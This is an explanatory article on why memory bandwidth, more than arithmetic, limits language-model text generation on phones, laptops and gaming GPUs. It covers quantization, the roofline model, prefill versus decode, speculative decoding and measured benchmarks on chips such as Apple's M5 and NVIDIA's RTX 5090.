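# Low-bit quantization and language models on consumer devices: why memory limits them more than arithmetic

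## How a language model runs on a phone or a personal computer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run mostly in data centres, and the user's phone or laptop only sends the question and shows the reply. Smaller models run on the device itself. Phone makers already ship them, and *Inference in the Shadows* (Xin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists uses such as Apple's notification summaries, Samsung's live translation of calls and Google's search of whatever is on the screen. Some people also download models and run them on a laptop or a gaming PC's graphics card.

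### Weights, tokens and bytes

A language model consists almost entirely of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A model's name often includes the number of weights. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. The list for Apple's larger on-device model has 262,144 entries, according to *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026). Pictures also take up tokens, with a phone screenshot using roughly 1,000 to 1,800, according to *NORmal* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026).

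Computers store numbers in bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Eight bits make a byte, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight, which people in the field loosely call full precision. Eight billion weights take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each, but only about 4 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. Four bits can encode only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so storing the weights in 4 bits means rounding each one to the nearest available value. Reducing the number of bits in this way is called quantization.

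Measured memory use is close to this arithmetic at 16 bits but less so at 4. In *LogbQuant*, Bohn, Dippold and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B at both precisions and recorded peak memory use of 15.71 GB at 16 bits and 5.87 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is well above 4 GB mainly because they left two layers at 16 bits: the one that turns tokens into numbers and the one that turns numbers back into tokens.

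### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a phone to draft a reply to an email. The model's 4 GB of weights are in storage, the flash drive that keeps data when the power is off. The phone first copies them into working memory, which is faster and holds whatever is running. At the 4.2 to 10 GB per second that Li and colleagues give for phone storage, copying takes 0.4 to 1 second. The phone does this only once, as long as the app can keep that memory.

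A phone could in principle instead fetch the weights from storage whenever it needs them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lever*, using the same model on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. Each token took 1.08 seconds, and reading from flash took 91% of that time. At that rate, a reply of 200 tokens, perhaps 150 words, would take more than three and a half minutes.

Once the weights are in working memory, the phone processes the whole prompt (here, the email plus the instruction) at once, in a phase called prefill. The processor fetches a block of weights, applies it to many tokens together, and goes on to the next block, so it does many calculations for each block it fetches. Prefill also produces the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the phone from processing the earlier tokens again.

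The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so in ordinary decoding the phone must finish one token before starting the next. Xin and colleagues explain that the processor has to read all the weights again for each token. For a 200-token reply, it reads the 4 GB of weights 200 times, or 800 GB in all.

The weights do not change from one token to the next, but the chip has no room to keep them next to the arithmetic units, so it has to read them from memory again for each token.

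### Storage, working memory and the chip

Arithmetic happens on the chip, beside a small memory that the arithmetic units can read with very little delay. Many Android flagships use Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, which include a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor specialised for AI work. *T-MAN* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NPU's on-chip memory holds 8 MB. Four GB of weights is 500 times as much. *Tandem* (2026), which describes a system for running models on these NPUs, explains that the processor therefore has to load the weights repeatedly, one block at a time. Each new block replaces an older one, so the first block is gone by the time the processor has used the last, and the processor has to load it again for the next token.

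A phone therefore has three levels of memory that matter for a language model. The sizes and speeds in the first two rows of the table below come from Li and colleagues, and the on-chip size comes from Wei and colleagues.

| Memory in a flagship phone | Size | Reading speed | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (flash) | 256–1,024 GB | 4.2–10 GB/s | every app, photo and model on the phone |
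| Working memory (DRAM) | 12–24 GB | up to 153.6 GB/s | whatever is running |
| On-chip memory | 8 MB | fastest of the three | the block of weights in use |

Flash storage transfers data more slowly than working memory and also takes longer to respond. A read from flash starts delivering data after about 40 microseconds, more than a thousand times as long as the roughly 30 nanoseconds for working memory.

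The speeds in the table are peaks for the newest standards, and phones that people already own are slower. *MNN-LLM* (2025), which describes software for running models on phones, gives about 58 GB/s for the previous generation of working memory and 0.45 to 3 GB/s for flash. Wei and colleagues found that data moved from working memory to the NPU's on-chip memory at 40 to 60 GB/s on Snapdragon hardware. So 50 GB/s is a safer guess than 150 GB/s for an ordinary recent phone.

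A model also cannot use all of a phone's working memory. A typical flagship phone has 16 GB, some of which the operating system and other apps need. Li and colleagues cite a measurement in which a single app could use at most 11 GB of the 16 with little else running, and they budget only about 8 GB for ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B fits into 8 GB at 4 bits but not at 16. A phone's general-purpose processor, graphics processor and NPU all share the same working memory. In a desktop PC with a separate graphics card, the card has its own memory, and the model runs at the card's full speed only if it fits there.

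Data-centre hardware has the same levels of memory, with much higher capacities and speeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 80 GB of working memory for a data-centre graphics processor, which recent models read at 2,000 to 3,350 GB/s. It lists about 19,000 GB/s for the on-chip memory. Even the slowest of these processors reads its working memory 13 times as fast as the newest phone does.

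A provider's second advantage is that it has many customers. A server can process many people's requests together, so one pass over the weights yields a token for each of them. The number of separate sequences that share a pass is the batch size. Bohn and colleagues ran the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia A40, a server card, and got 31 tokens per second at a batch size of 1 and 875 at a batch size of 32, or 28 times the output. One person with one phone usually has one conversation going, and Wei and colleagues call a batch size of 1 the common case on consumer devices. The phone then has to read billions of weights to produce a single token for its one user.

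### Consumer, edge, open-weight, quantized, local

Consumer deployment means running a model on hardware that people buy for private use, such as a phone, a laptop or a home graphics card. Edge deployment is a broader engineering term for running a model on any device at or near the place where the data is produced, rather than in a data centre. Such devices include cars, security cameras and factory machines as well as phones.

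People confuse the terms "open-weight", "quantized" and "local" because the typical hobbyist's model is all three, but none of them implies the others.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Google's Gemma 4 family is open-weight, and its largest member has 31 billion weights. Google estimates that this model needs about 70 GB of memory at its default 16 bits, 35 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits, including a fifth added for overhead. Few home computers have 70 GB to spare, so a person who wants the 16-bit version will probably rent a server, where the model is still open-weight but is neither quantized nor local.

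Quantization is just as common in data centres, where memory also costs money. AFM 3 Cloud, one of the models behind Apple's assistant features, is quantized even though it runs on Apple's servers and outsiders cannot download it. Apple reports that it compressed its models with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it.

A model is local if it runs on the user's own device. Apple has two local language models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. Both are quantized but not open-weight. Simon examined the larger one on a Mac and found its weights in a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per weight. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Simon never opened the file and instead inferred the design from what the Mac read from disk and how much memory and power it used. TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced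 on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026) reports that most iPhones have too little memory for the model.

Products that run an unquantized model locally are hard to find. Wei and colleagues write that the big companies' on-device models all use low-bit formats because memory is so limited. But a local model doesn't have to be quantized or published. For example, a student could train a small model on a laptop, keep it at 16 bits and never release it.

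A local model may still come with its maker's safeguards, but whoever runs an open-weight model can decide whether to use any. On the Mac that Simon examined, a separate process holds two small safety models that, judging by their names, screen each request before the main model answers. Users of Apple's model cannot retrain it or choose to stay on an older version, whereas someone who downloads Gemma 4 can do both and can also run it without any screening.

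### The software

Most people who run open-weight models at home use one of a few free programs, either directly or underneath another app. The best known is llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, and in his original notes, quoted in Willison (2026), he described it as "hacked in an evening". The llama.cpp file format, GGUF, stores a model's weights, usually quantized, and the information needed to run them in a single file. According to the llama.cpp instructions, the user can start the model with one short command that includes the file's name. The program handles formats from 1.5 to 8 bits, according to AMD's *What is llama.cpp?*, and Google publishes ready-made 4-bit GGUF files for every size of Gemma 4.

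Ollama downloads a model by name and runs it. It is built on llama.cpp and is meant for people who would rather not handle the files themselves. MLX is Apple's free software library for running and training models on the chips in its Macs.

### The claim about memory

The central claim about all these devices is that memory limits language models on them more than arithmetic does. A device needs enough working memory to hold the weights, and it has to read them fast enough to generate text at a bearable speed. By this account, it runs short of memory or reading speed well before it runs short of multiplications per second. If that is right, quantization eases both limits, because a 4-bit copy of the weights takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit copy, and the device has to read about a quarter as much data for each token. One question is whether the claim is true, and on which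 devices and for which parts of the work. Another is what follows for safety and access if it is: whether a model still refuses harmful requests after its weights have been rounded to sixteen values, how capable a model people can then run on hardware they can afford, and what happens to misuse when people can use a model without going through a company.

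## What it means for memory to limit speed

A resource is the binding constraint on speed if the device cannot go faster without more of it. The test is to increase one resource, hold the others fixed, and see whether speed rises. Suppose a laptop generates 10 tokens per second. If doubling its arithmetic speed leaves it at 10 but doubling its memory bandwidth raises it to 20, then bandwidth is the binding constraint, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

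A resource can be scarce without limiting speed. The scarcest memory on a phone is the 8 MB on the NPU. Doubling it would let the chip keep another 8 MB of a 4 GB model, or 0.2% of the weights, so the phone would run only about 0.2% faster.

The resource that limits speed is not always the most expensive one. A buyer who pays for 32 GB of memory instead of 16 gets no extra speed from a model that already fitted into 16. Nor does the resource that uses the most energy always limit speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give rough figures for an older generation of chips, on which reading 8 bytes from working memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and one arithmetic operation took only a few. A read uses just as much energy during prefill, yet arithmetic usually limits speed there.

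Patel and Singh also treat the shortage of data-centre memory that began in 2025 as a strong signal that memory is the binding constraint. The shortage shows only that memory is hard to buy. Whether more bandwidth would make a given chip generate text faster depends on how the chip spends its time, and their better argument, the roofline model, addresses that.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, describe a computer by two numbers: how many operations it can do per second at its peak, and how many bytes it can read from memory per second. Any piece of work needs a certain number of operations and a certain number of bytes. The chip can fetch the next block of data while it calculates with the current one, so the two times overlap, and only the longer one counts:

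time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

Operations divided by bytes is the arithmetic intensity of the work. (Williams and colleagues prefer "operational intensity", because they count only the bytes that come from main memory.) The same limit, written as a speed, is:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × intensity)

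Plotted against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then stays flat. The line flattens at the chip's balance point, where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. Work below that intensity is memory-bound, and work above it is compute-bound.

Whether a chip is memory-bound depends on the program it runs. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two AMD server processors. The Opteron X2 had a balance point of about 1 operation per byte. Its successor, the X4, had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed, but AMD kept the same socket, so memory bandwidth stayed the same and the balance point rose to 4.4. A program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the extra arithmetic speed, one with an intensity of 2 could run about twice as fast, and only programs above 4.4 could get the full fourfold gain.

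### Operations and bytes in a language model

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. The chip also reads the weights and the KV cache in each decode step. When the batch is small and the conversation is short, the weights make up most of that data.

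Suppose a model has N weights of b bits each, and the device processes B sequences together. Then one decode step involves:

- operations: about 2 × N × B
- bytes: about N × b ÷ 8
- arithmetic intensity: 2NB ÷ (Nb/8) = 16B/b operations per byte

For one user, the intensity is 1 operation per byte at 16 bits, 2 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same value for models on small devices. The number of weights cancels out, so a larger model is slower but no more memory-bound than a smaller one. Quantization raises the intensity because the chip reads fewer bytes for the same number of operations.

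The formula ignores the KV cache, which matters more with longer conversations and more users, since each user has a separate cache. For 32 users and 8-bit weights, the formula gives 64 operations per byte. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, include the cache and get about 42 operations per byte for Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights.

In prefill, all the prompt's tokens share one pass over the weights, so the prompt length replaces B. Processing a 500-token email with a 4-bit model has an intensity of about 2,000. Memory bandwidth therefore limits speed mainly during decode.

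### Where real chips balance

The fastest chip in Intel's early 2026 laptop range is the Core Ultra X9 388H. Intel (2026) lists its graphics processor at 122 trillion operations per second, a figure that normally counts 8-bit arithmetic, and its memory at 9,600 million transfers per second. Each transfer carries 128 bits, according to the specification page *Intel Core Ultra 5 338H vs Intel Core Ultra X9 388H*, so the memory bandwidth is 153.6 GB/s. Dividing operations by bandwidth gives a balance point of 794 operations per byte for 8-bit arithmetic. If 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed, as it does on NVIDIA's cards, the balance point is about 400.

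NVIDIA's specifications for the GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, list 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which works out to 117 operations per byte. NVIDIA also lists an arithmetic figure twice as high, but it relies on a zero-skipping feature that ordinary models do not use.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Bandwidth | Balance point | Decode, one user, 16 bits | Decode, one user, 4 bits |
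|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | about 61 trillion | 153.6 GB/s | about 400 | 1 | 4 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 209.5 trillion | 1,792 GB/s | 117 | 1 | 4 |

The last three columns are in operations per byte. Even with a 4-bit model, the graphics card could do 29 times as much arithmetic as decode needs in the time it takes to read the weights, and the laptop could do about 100 times as much.

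Bi and colleagues give much lower balance points, from 9 to 38, for five devices that include a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer), an Apple laptop and the older RTX 3090. Their top figure seems to be for the RTX 3090 without its tensor cores, the units that specialise in the multiplications language models need; NVIDIA's specifications give 76 with them. The low figures are harder to dismiss. On a device that balances at 9, a 4-bit model is still memory-bound, but reading takes only about twice as long as arithmetic. With a 2-bit model, whose intensity is 8, the two would take almost equally long, and doubling the speed of just one would help very little.

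### The argument in five premises

The case that bandwidth limits decode for a single user rests on five premises:

1. The chip reads every weight for each token.
2. The weights do not fit into the chip's own memory.
3. With one user, the chip uses each weight for only one token before it has to read it again.
4. The chip can do far more arithmetic per byte than decode needs.
5. Nothing else takes significant time.

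The first three are enough to cap speed, because they mean the whole model has to move from memory to the chip for every token. The other two concern how close a device gets to that cap. A device with very slow arithmetic, or with software that wastes a lot of time, would stay far below it, and more bandwidth would help little or not at all.

For each token, the chip reads every weight in an ordinary model except in the table that turns tokens into numbers, where it looks up only the entry it needs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the relevant size is smaller than that of the whole model.

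Whether the weights fit on the chip depends on the hardware. The RTX 5090 has about 100 MB of shared on-chip memory, and the Intel laptop chip has 18 MB in its largest cache. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, about 40 times what the RTX 5090 can hold on its chip. A model with 100 million weights would take up 50 MB at 4 bits and could fit there, but it would be a poor chatbot. Davies and colleagues also model a hypothetical chip with 512 MB of on-chip memory that it can read at 117,000 GB/s, about 29 times as fast as the working memory in their model of a current data-centre chip. With many such chips together, even a large model would no longer depend on working memory.

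*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much reuse matters by comparing two older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel server processor. The two have nearly the same structure and need about the same amount of arithmetic, but BERT processes a whole text at once, as in prefill, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time, as in decode. GPT-2 took much longer at every text length tested. A single user can get some reuse through speculative decoding, in which the device predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass.

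The weakest premise is that nothing else takes significant time. Davies and colleagues add a separate term for delays that overlap with neither reading nor arithmetic, but they leave out software overhead and assume the chip almost always fetches data before needing it. Much of the delay they do count comes from coordinating many chips, which a phone or laptop does not have to do. Software overhead remains, though, and memory rarely reaches its advertised speed. In the measurements by Williams and colleagues, the Opteron X4 system sustained 16.6 GB/s out of a nominal 21.2 GB/s. The blog article *How fast can an LLM go?* compares theoretical limits with published benchmarks on data-centre hardware and finds that most set-ups reach 20 to 50% of the limit.

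Overhead reduces the speedup from extra bandwidth but does not necessarily eliminate it. If reading the weights and overhead each take half of the time per token, doubling the bandwidth makes the device 1.33 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Bandwidth is still a binding constraint, but so is whatever causes the overhead.

### The speed ceiling

If the whole model has to cross from memory to the chip for every token, the highest possible speed for one user is:

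tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Apple's M5, a laptop and tablet chip, reads memory at 153 GB/s. An 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes up 16 GB, so the chip can generate at most 153 ÷ 16, or about 9.6, tokens per second. A typical 4-bit format averages about 4.5 bits per weight because it also stores scaling factors for converting the rounded values back into ordinary numbers. In that format, the model takes up 4.5 GB, and the limit rises to 34 tokens per second.

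| Device | Bandwidth | Ceiling at 16 bits | Ceiling at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recent phone | about 50 GB/s | too large for memory | 11 tokens/s |
| Laptop with Apple M5 | 153 GB/s | 9.6 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s | 398 tokens/s |

Arithmetic alone would allow much higher speeds. Each token needs about 16 billion operations. The Intel laptop chip has almost the same bandwidth as the M5 and takes 29 milliseconds to read 4.5 GB. At 61 trillion operations per second, it can do the arithmetic for a token in roughly 0.26 milliseconds. If reading took no time, the chip could generate about 3,800 tokens per second.

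Doubling the memory bandwidth raises the ceiling from 34 to 68 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed leaves it at 34, because the 0.26 milliseconds of arithmetic already overlap with the memory reads. Intel would have to increase the bandwidth about 110-fold, with the arithmetic speed unchanged, before arithmetic became the limit.

These upper limits assume an empty conversation. As the conversation grows, the chip also has to read a larger KV cache for each token, which lowers the limits.

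### When arithmetic takes over

Adding users raises the intensity, and at some batch size it reaches the chip's balance point. Setting 16B/b equal to the balance point gives that batch size:

B = balance point × b ÷ 16

On the RTX 5090, the threshold is 117 sequences at 16 bits but only 29 at 4 bits. On the Intel laptop chip, it falls from about 400 to about 100. Above the threshold, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and shrinking the weights further does not speed it up. Quantization therefore speeds up a model most for a single user at home, and less for a provider whose servers handle hundreds of requests together. A home user could also pass the threshold, for example by running 30 agents in parallel on one graphics card, though the agents' separate KV caches would raise it.

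This calculation assumes that the chip expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying them. If the chip also multiplies at lower precision, it does so faster, and the threshold may not fall at all. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates a threshold of 295 tokens for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre processor, with 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the chip reads twice as many bytes and calculates at half the speed, so the threshold is again 295. The RTX 5090 does 4-bit arithmetic eight times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a model that used 4-bit numbers throughout would not become compute-bound until about 234 sequences.

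### Why arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Computer scientists anticipated this problem well before language models. Gholami and colleagues quote John Ousterhout's 1990 warning that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" and gave a simple argument for it. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and fetches the other 20% from working memory. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, fetching alone averages more than one cycle per item, and faster arithmetic no longer helps. Decode is much worse, because nearly all of the weights have to come from working memory.

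Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to 20 years of server hardware and found that peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold, so the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory rose roughly 600-fold.

This is partly because a chip designer can add arithmetic units within a single chip, while increasing bandwidth requires more or faster connections between chips, and often new memory, a new socket or a new circuit board, as the two Opterons illustrate. Designers of AI chips also favoured arithmetic. According to Gholami and colleagues, they often gave up on-chip memory to make room for more arithmetic units, and the switch to 16-bit numbers alone allowed arithmetic speed to increase more than tenfold.

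The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth sometimes narrows from one product to the next. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, NVIDIA raised 16-bit arithmetic speed 2.3-fold and bandwidth by only 8%, which moved the balance point from 76 to 164 operations per byte. For the RTX 5090, it widened the memory connection from 384 to 512 bits and switched to a faster type of memory. Bandwidth rose by 78% and arithmetic speed by 27%, so the balance point fell to 117, which is still almost 30 times the number of operations per byte that a 4-bit model requires for one user.

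Arithmetic speed has recently grown faster than memory bandwidth in Apple's laptop chips. Apple says that the M5's graphics processor has more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of the M4's, while memory bandwidth rose by nearly 30%. When Apple (2026) announced the larger M5 Pro and M5 Max, it said their higher bandwidth made token generation faster. If the roofline model is right, an M5 could process a long prompt up to four times as fast as an M4, but generate the answer only about 30% faster.

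## Measured tests of the memory limit, and the cases where arithmetic limits instead

### Newer chips and faster clocks

Apple's timings of six models on an M4 and an M5 MacBook Pro test this prediction. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long and the answers 128. The M5's memory bandwidth is 28% higher, and its graphics processor has new units much like NVIDIA's tensor cores.

| Model | Prefill, M5 relative to M4 | Decode, M5 relative to M4 |
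|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 3.57× | 1.27× |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 3.62× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | 3.97× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 bits | 4.06× | 1.19× |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4 bits | 3.33× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4 bits | 3.52× | 1.25× |

In Apple's tests of the M5, no model wrote its answer more than 27% faster, although peak arithmetic speed had more than quadrupled. If arithmetic had limited decode, the gains should have been much larger, and Apple had no reason to understate them because it was advertising the chip. Prefill, which Apple measured as the time to the first token, sped up far more than the 28% increase in bandwidth could explain, so arithmetic must have been the main limit there.

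Still, two things changed at once between the M4 and the M5. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) ran a cleaner test in simulation, changing the processor's clock speed but not the memory. Arithmetic limited decode at clock speeds up to 400 MHz, but from 600 MHz memory was the limit, and a faster clock no longer shortened the time per token. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern on real data-centre graphics processors, where the time per token levels off at high clock speeds while prefill keeps getting faster.

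Adding a second processor that shares the same memory also increases arithmetic capacity without increasing memory bandwidth. *EdgeAgent* (2026) split matrix multiplications between an Apple M4's general-purpose processor and its graphics processor. The speedup shrank as the matrices grew, because both processors shared the same bandwidth.

### Larger models and more users on the same memory

If memory bandwidth is the limit, a model three times as large should run at about a third of the speed. Hu, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* on a Sophgo BM1684X, a chip for small devices that reads memory at 64 GB/s. Their largest 4-bit model took up 5.39 GB, 3.2 times as much as their smallest, and ran 3.0 times slower, at 9.84 tokens per second instead of 30.

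A larger model also needs more arithmetic, so the slowdown alone does not show that memory is the limit. But the chip used 78 to 83% of its peak memory bandwidth with every model. The largest model has about 9 billion weights and needs about 18 billion operations per token. At 9.84 tokens per second, that is roughly 1% of the 16 trillion operations per second the chip can do.

NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for running models locally, with 128 GB of memory that it reads at 273 GB/s. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, a program for serving models to many users, tested it in *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review*. Running an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the Spark generated 20.5 tokens per second for one user, about 60% of its theoretical ceiling. At a batch size of 32, it generated 368 tokens per second in total. That is 18 times the output for 32 times the users, which falls short of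 the linear scaling LMSYS describes. Each pass over the weights took 87 milliseconds instead of 49 but produced 32 tokens instead of one.

Prefill ran at about 8,000 tokens per second at both batch sizes. Adding users did not help because a single long prompt already gives the chip enough tokens to process in parallel. For one user, the Spark processed 390 times as many tokens per second in prefill as in decode, with the same weights and about the same arithmetic per token, so its arithmetic units must have been almost idle during decode.

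A comparison with the RTX 5090 doesn't establish whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits the Spark. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the Spark generated 49.7 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 generated 205, or 4.1 times as many. LMSYS takes this as confirmation that bandwidth limits the Spark. However, the RTX 5090 has 6.6 times the Spark's bandwidth, and it was also about 4.1 times as fast in prefill, so arithmetic could also explain the result. If the Spark had spent the full 20.1 milliseconds per token reading memory, the RTX 5090 should have needed only 3.1. It took 4.9, which suggests that something other than bandwidth was also slowing the RTX 5090.

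### Prefill and long prompts

How much prefill matters to a user depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. In Apple's test, the M5 took just under 10 seconds to process the 4,096-token prompt with the 14-billion-weight model. The M4 took about four times as long, or close to 40 seconds. Writing the 128-token answer takes an M4 about 9 seconds at best, given its bandwidth and a model of about 8 GB. Most of the wait on the M4 was therefore due to arithmetic.

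Bi and colleagues compared four kinds of task on several devices, including a laptop with Apple's M1 Pro chip. Tasks with long prompts and short answers, such as summarising a document, came closest to the limit set by arithmetic. Tasks with short prompts and long answers, such as creative writing, remained strongly memory-bound. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 made a large difference to the writing tasks and a much smaller one to the summaries.

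The order of the tasks in Bi and colleagues' plot is more convincing than the intensity values. For short prompts with long answers at 16 bits, they plot intensities below 0.04 operations per byte, but their formula for decode gives about 1.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, which gives even a single user some reuse of each weight, pairs the model that the user wants to run with a much smaller one, called the draft model. Each round has four steps:

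1. The draft model writes the next few tokens, say four, one at a time. This is quick because it has few weights to read.
2. The large model processes all four guesses in one pass, as it would process part of a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for the token at each position.
3. The software goes through the guesses in order and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones, and picks a replacement using the large model's probabilities.
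4. If it accepts all four, the same pass also provides a fifth token.

The rule for accepting a guess ensures that the text has the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it probability *q*, the software accepts it with probability *p/q*, or always if *p* is larger. After a rejection, the software picks a replacement from the tokens whose *p* exceeds *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

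For example, suppose the large model would write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, while the draft model would write "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%. The software keeps seven out of nine "tea" guesses, so "tea" appears 70% of the time. It replaces the rejected guesses, 20% of the total, with "coffee". Added to the 10% that the draft model proposed, these bring "coffee" to 30%.

The method saves time only if checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, so it also tests whether a chip has spare arithmetic capacity. *RVQ Position Aware Speculative Decoding for On Device Text to Speech* (2026) measured this using part of a speech model that generates tokens in the same way. Checking 32 positions took 5.3% longer than computing one on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, and 13.6% longer on a MacBook with an M3 Pro chip.

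*Pando* (Dumoulin, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) combined measurements of how many guesses a model accepts with a roofline model of the hardware to calculate what a well-designed version could achieve on small devices. On a typical device, generation would be 5.3 times as fast. Even then, memory would be the limit on every small device modelled, so faster arithmetic would not help.

Measured speedups on consumer machines are much smaller. LMSYS measured a speedup of up to 2 times on the Spark, and *EdgeAgent* reports at most 1.69 times on a task with predictable output. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, tried five combinations of models and software on an Apple laptop with 18 GB of memory. The best combination, which used a draft model with 0.5 billion weights and a large model with 3 billion, made generation 1.61 times as fast.

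Three of the five combinations were slower than ordinary decoding, and one of them took three times as long. Its draft model took 18 milliseconds per token, while the model it was meant to speed up took 13.6. All three were also slowed by using llama.cpp to check the guesses, because for small batches on this laptop it read the weights again for each token. With a 7-billion-weight model, checking two tokens took 51 milliseconds and checking five took 165. The two combinations that gained speed used PyTorch, another software library, which took only 1.2 times as long to check five tokens as to check one.

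Speculative decoding also helps less when a server has many users. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) found that the gains often shrink as the batch grows and sometimes turn into losses, because the other users' requests already use the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

### Processors that cannot keep up with their memory

On a weak processor, unpacking the weights can take longer than reading them from memory. The processor has to extract each 4-bit weight, convert it into an ordinary number and scale it before multiplying.

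Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) compared two small NVIDIA boards in *LazyWeights*. The Jetson Nano has an old graphics processor with 128 cores and a measured memory bandwidth of 22.5 GB/s. The newer Jetson Orin Nano Super has 1,024 cores and 102 GB/s. With their own software, the Nano used only 34 to 35% of its bandwidth and the Orin used 40 to 64%. They conclude that instructions limit the Nano's speed and bandwidth limits the Orin's.

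The best evidence that memory was not limiting the Nano comes from a rewrite of the code that unpacks and multiplies the weights. The new code cut the time per token from 585 to 261 milliseconds for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 474 to 152 milliseconds for one version of SmolLM, an even smaller model. The board and its memory stayed the same, so better code could not have more than doubled the speed if memory had been the limit.

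Sanyal and colleagues also compressed the quantized weights further by giving common values shorter codes, which leaves fewer bytes to read but more work to unpack. On the Orin, unpacking these codes in software made each token take 2.5 to 3.2 times as long. To avoid this slowdown, they propose a small decoding circuit between memory and processor, but so far they have only a prototype on a reprogrammable chip and projections of its effect on speed.

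Speculative decoding gave mixed results on the Nano because the device had so little spare arithmetic capacity. When its graphics processor ran Phi-3-mini, a pass over eight tokens took 3.6 times as long as a pass over one, whereas the iPhone in the speech test barely slowed down for 32. Speculative decoding still brought a modest gain on the Nano's graphics processor, but when llama.cpp ran on the general-purpose processor, speculative decoding made each token take 28 to 32% longer.

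### Fixed overhead on fast chips

A very fast chip can also fall short of its bandwidth limit because of the time spent starting programs. To generate a token, a graphics processor runs a few hundred small programs, called kernels, one after another, and the computer's general-purpose processor has to start each one. Starting them takes about the same time however fast the memory is, so it takes up a larger share of the total time on faster hardware.

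*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested the memory limit on four NVIDIA data-centre cards with bandwidths from 300 to 3,350 GB/s. Chen ran three models, each with 7 to 8 billion 16-bit weights, for one user at four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For each of the other 44, Chen compared the median time of 30 decode steps with the memory floor, which is the time needed to read the weights and the KV cache at the advertised bandwidth.

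With Qwen-2.5-7B and the shortest context, the slowest card, the L4, took 63 milliseconds per token. The minimum time set by its memory bandwidth was 51 milliseconds, or 81% of the measured time. The fastest card, the H100, took 17 milliseconds, and its minimum was 4.6 milliseconds, or 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only 3.7 times as fast.

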